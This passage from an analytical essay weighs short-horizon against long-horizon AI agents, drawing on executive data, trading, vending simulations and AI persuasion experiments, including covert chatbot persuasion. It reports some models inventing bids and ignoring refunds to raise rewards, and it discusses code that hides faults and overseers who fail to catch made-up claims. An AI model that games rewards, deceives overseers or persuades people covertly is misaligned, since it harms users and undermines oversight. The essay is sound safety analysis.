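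Their main reason is that the world becomes unpredictable over long periods. A supercomputer beats a rule of thumb at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but for a day three months away, neither does much better than the seasonal average. Extra intelligence should therefore help most over intermediate periods, where events are hard but not impossible to predict. However clever a plan is, it will usually fail early if it depends on a long chain of moves and countermoves.

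Barak and Edelman cite evidence about people from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above, even though the executives earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to long-term leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent.

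Barak and Edelman then compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a human could understand the reason and check whether market share rose. This adviser resembles Carlsmith's, which is rewarded for one suggestion at a time. The AI chief executive follows a strategy that nobody can explain briefly and that pays off only if the company sticks with it, so the board has to trust it blindly. They doubt that a sensible board would agree to this.

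They also expect training to favour short horizons. If any step can lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward at the end falls exponentially with the number of steps, just as small errors compound on a long task. Outside games, the learner usually can't go back and try again.

### Replies to the argument

One commenter in the online discussion agreed that AI would probably have its biggest advantage in short, well-defined decisions, but thought the evidence about chief executives was almost worthless. The commenter argued that chief executives are still unusually clever, that experience matters a great deal, that boards do not always pick the best person, and that executives' high pay, if anything, suggests their abilities matter. Another commenter pointed to a study of the same Swedish data in which cleverer executives ran larger companies and earned more, although the effect was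 modest. Edelman conceded that this might be the weakest part of the essay, but suggested that advice from short-term AI might make up for any intelligence an executive lacked.

Another reply was that the differences among humans may be tiny compared with the difference between humans and a future AI. Barak accepted that something might change at a level of intelligence far above any person's, but saw no reason to expect it.

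The first commenter's main objection was that companies might end up with long-term AI even if they didn't want its strategic skill. Suppose a company uses an AI to write software. The company can judge the code by reading it, or by running it and seeing what users report in the first hour. Running the code is usually much more informative, but it also rewards code that hides faults or suppresses complaints. If the company discovers such tricks months later and trains the AI not to repeat them, the AI may learn to be honest. Or it may learn to avoid only the tricks that someone would eventually discover, in which case the company has trained it to care about the distant future in order to get better code.

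Barak answered that a company can divide the work among several AI systems, each with its own measure of success. One proposes a feature and predicts, for example, that it will make the website faster. Others write the code, test it and evaluate the result. The commenter expected companies to do this, but compared it to people with no knowledge of software supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good today. Experts usually earn trust over many years, and the commenter was unsure how far a system without trust could replace that.

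Others questioned the division between short and long goals. A reader of the essay objected that mathematicians and software engineers also need long-term plans, while many companies think mainly about the next quarter. The first commenter suspected that most long-term planning is ordinary short-term reasoning applied to questions about the future. If that is right, training on short tasks can already teach most of it.

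### Testing both sides

The beer game is evidence against a simple version of the claim about unpredictability. Its players did ten times worse than they could have, even though customers changed their behaviour only once. The players' own orders caused the chaos, and better reasoning about delay would have removed most of it. But the remedy was a one-line rule that any manager can check. So thinking ahead can bring large gains, and a human with a good adviser could still get them.

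Trading gives limited further support to Barak and Edelman's view that boards would be reluctant to trust an AI chief executive. A human board could not tell for many years whether an AI investor with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 was skilled or lucky. But skill that is hard to detect can still be valuable. An extra 7.5 percentage points of return a year, reinvested for 16 years, multiplies an investment about threefold on average. Firms that trusted such an investor without proof would be far ahead of those that waited for it, though firms that chose the wrong investor would be bankrupt.

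The vending results support the commenter's worry about judging by outcomes. Andon Labs scored the models on money alone, and some invented bids and ignored refunds to make more. The results are weaker evidence that judging by outcomes produces long-term goals, because the misconduct made money within the simulated year and nobody had trained the models on frauds discovered later.

Results from the shops and cafés don't yet support either side. They show that human supervision of individual steps is still very useful, because staff and checklists caught errors that the agents missed. Supervision may become less useful as the agents' judgement improves, and the remaining mistakes will be harder for staff to notice.

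A version of the contest between the two firms could run on Vending-Bench 2. One team would pair an AI that is rewarded immediately for each suggestion with a person who approves or rejects it. The other would be the same AI trained on the year-end balance. For a fair contest, the organisers would also have to count the value of the business on the last day, including its stock and customer goodwill. Even then, the simulation would leave out decisions like Luna's three-year lease.

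## Persuasion campaigns

Persuasion campaigns have different goals. Some aim to change what a person thinks right after a conversation, some aim to change what the person thinks months later, and some aim to get the person to act, such as by donating or voting. An election campaign can last for months, and its success depends on the votes people cast at the end, so it seems to call for an agent that plans over months.

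Answering a survey question takes seconds, so a short episode can reward a change of opinion right after a conversation, but not the opinion the person holds three months later. It can also reward acts that people can complete during the conversation, such as donating or signing a petition, but a vote may be months away. Because the ballot is secret, a campaign never observes how a particular person voted, so even a long-horizon agent would have to learn from surveys and overall results.

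### Conversations with immediate results

AI models already persuade better than skilled people in text conversations, at least when the result is measured immediately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI without knowing which, then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

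The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI models beat them by 4.6 points. Professional canvassers moved opinions 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI. After coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind it.

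The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, so much of its advantage probably came from how much information it could supply. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how often it actually did so. This is a bad sign for an overseer who sets an agent's reward after hearing its arguments, as the operator in the sealed room does.

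In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

Developers can also train for immediate persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted, at each turn, how much a participant's opinion would change. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies per turn and sent the one predicted to change the participant's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, but added less than one point on average for leading models. Like MONA, the method uses a forecast to guide each step, and it needed no results from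 after the conversation.

Rewarding a model for changing people's opinions may not be a good way to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the second experiment, a strategy based on facts about the issue was among the best of eight at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

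The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. They had only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. But a weak correlation is plausible, because opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A campaign that wants signatures should therefore reward signatures, which is possible in a short episode.

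### How long a change of opinion lasts

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. In another experiment, in late summer 2024, over 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris one. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment.

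The longest follow-up comes from the contest with debaters and canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again after 5 to 10 months.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points) | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. If the effect had shrunk by 60 per cent every month, only about 1 per cent would have remained after five months, so the fading seems to slow down and leave a small lasting change. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

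The immediate result was a useful proxy here, because the AI was still ahead of the human persuaders months later. It might be less useful for choosing between two AI strategies. Suppose one strategy moves opinions by 12 points but only 15 per cent of the effect lasts, while another moves them by 6 points and half the effect lasts. The second has the larger lasting effect, 3 points against 1.8, but an agent rewarded right after the conversation would learn the first.

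The effects of some methods may well last longer than those of others. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* notes that several studies found that a brief conversation with a trained canvasser had effects lasting at least three months, and that some of these conversations included elements designed to make the effect persist. An overseer who knew which elements worked could reward an episodic agent for using them, without waiting three months each time.

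### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers have rarely tested persuasion that continues for weeks. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reviewed a decade of experiments in one leading journal and found that participants typically spent 101 seconds with the material meant to influence them.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a much longer test, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for the next eight weeks.

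- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was to do this only when the conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two.
- A control group of 1,106 people used the chatbot without the instruction.
- The other 632 also used it without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Everyone else had a conversation about autumn at that point.

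The researchers measured the covert effect against both other groups before these final conversations. They measured the effect of the open conversation against the control group immediately afterwards.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
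| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect barely passed the planned statistical test on the three-question scale. On the single question about $1,500 a month, it was indistinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot seldom had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention. The rate was this low even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page in the sixth and seventh weeks to create more openings. People in the group had an average of only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side. Adjusting for the people who had none doubles the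 estimated effect to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The covert arguments were also much shorter. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations, compared with 212 in open ones.

Timing probably exaggerates the gap as well. People answered the survey right after the open conversation, whereas a covert argument could be weeks old by then. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. This pattern is consistent with the effect fading over time, but the researchers chose the comparison after the experiment, and people with recent openings may differ from the rest.

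Nobody measured how long either effect lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first covert effect was so small. An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests how quickly such effects might fade. Paid participants discussed social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at the time and 0.10 three weeks later. After nine weeks the difference was 0.03 and no longer detectable. If a third of the open conversation's 21-point effect on basic income lasted a month, about 7 points would remain, still more than the covert method achieved.

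### What repetition and planning might add

The eight-week result suggests that repeating a brief argument adds little. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. However, comparing roughly one brief argument with two is weak evidence about the effect of twenty. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out twice the average effect among people with somewhat more openings than average.

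The experiment is even weaker evidence about an agent that plans, because nobody trained the chatbot to change opinions over eight weeks. The researchers tuned its instruction on the opening messages of old conversations, so that it would raise basic income often, naturally and about equally for and against. An agent trained on the final survey might learn to build an argument over several conversations, or to leave some users alone until they trusted it. The covert effect was larger among people who already trusted the platform (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

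Such an agent might also learn to save its best argument for the day before the survey. This would raise its reward without making the change in opinion last longer, so an eight-week horizon would not guarantee a lasting result.

A large AI company would have enough data to train an agent this way. With 2,566 people in the final comparison, the standard error was 0.018 standard deviations. With a million people, it would be about 0.0009, small enough to detect a difference of about 0.003 between two strategies, and the company could run six rounds a year. Persuasion over two months therefore falls in the range of delays where an episodic restriction should limit an agent the most.

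The cost still depends on whether there is anything to gain from planning across conversations. Suppose that people have one open conversation a month, that each adds 13 points and that 40 per cent of any change survives to the next month. The total right after a conversation would level off at about 22 points:

$$\frac{13}{1 - 0.4} \approx 22$$

An episodic agent could run a persuasion campaign as well as a planner if somebody else arranged the monthly conversations, because making each one as persuasive as possible would also maximise their total effect. A planner would do better only if the conversations affected one another, for instance if an early one without an argument made a later one more convincing.

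There is little evidence on this so far. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of repeated persuasive conversations with AI, with more than 30,000 turns and measures of persuasion after each session. It could show whether later conversations add to the effect of earlier ones, but not what an agent would achieve if developers trained it on the final result. To test this, researchers could train one chatbot on people's opinions right after each conversation and another on their opinions after eight weeks, then compare the chatbots' effects a month after the last conversations. They would have to let both chatbots argue openly, because otherwise the chatbots might have too few chances to persuade for any difference to show.

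### From opinions to votes

Votes are much harder to change than survey answers. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have zero average effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. Contact long before election day did appear to persuade people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but it later faded.

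An agent rewarded for changing opinions in spring could therefore earn a lot of reward without winning any extra votes in November. Waiting until the last week would leave less time for the effect to fade, but contact near an election usually had no effect. AI conversations may work better than the leaflets, calls and visits in these experiments. However, most of the evidence for them comes from paid study participants, and a campaign would have to persuade voters to start the conversation.

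Early measurements can still help a campaign decide whom to talk to. Kalla and Broockman's summary of their research describes how Working America, a canvassing group, ran experiments early in several races and found subgroups of voters it could persuade. Later studies showed that these voters remained persuadable until election day. In one state, choosing voters this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than relying on polls, experience and intuition.

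The canvassers did not need to plan over months for this to work, because the organisation ran the experiments and chose the voters. An episodic agent could replace the canvassers and earn its reward from each conversation. It could probably analyse the early experiments too, since their results would already be in. The organisation would still have to decide to spend money on experiments months before the election, because an agent that counted only today's conversations would spend it on talking to more people instead.
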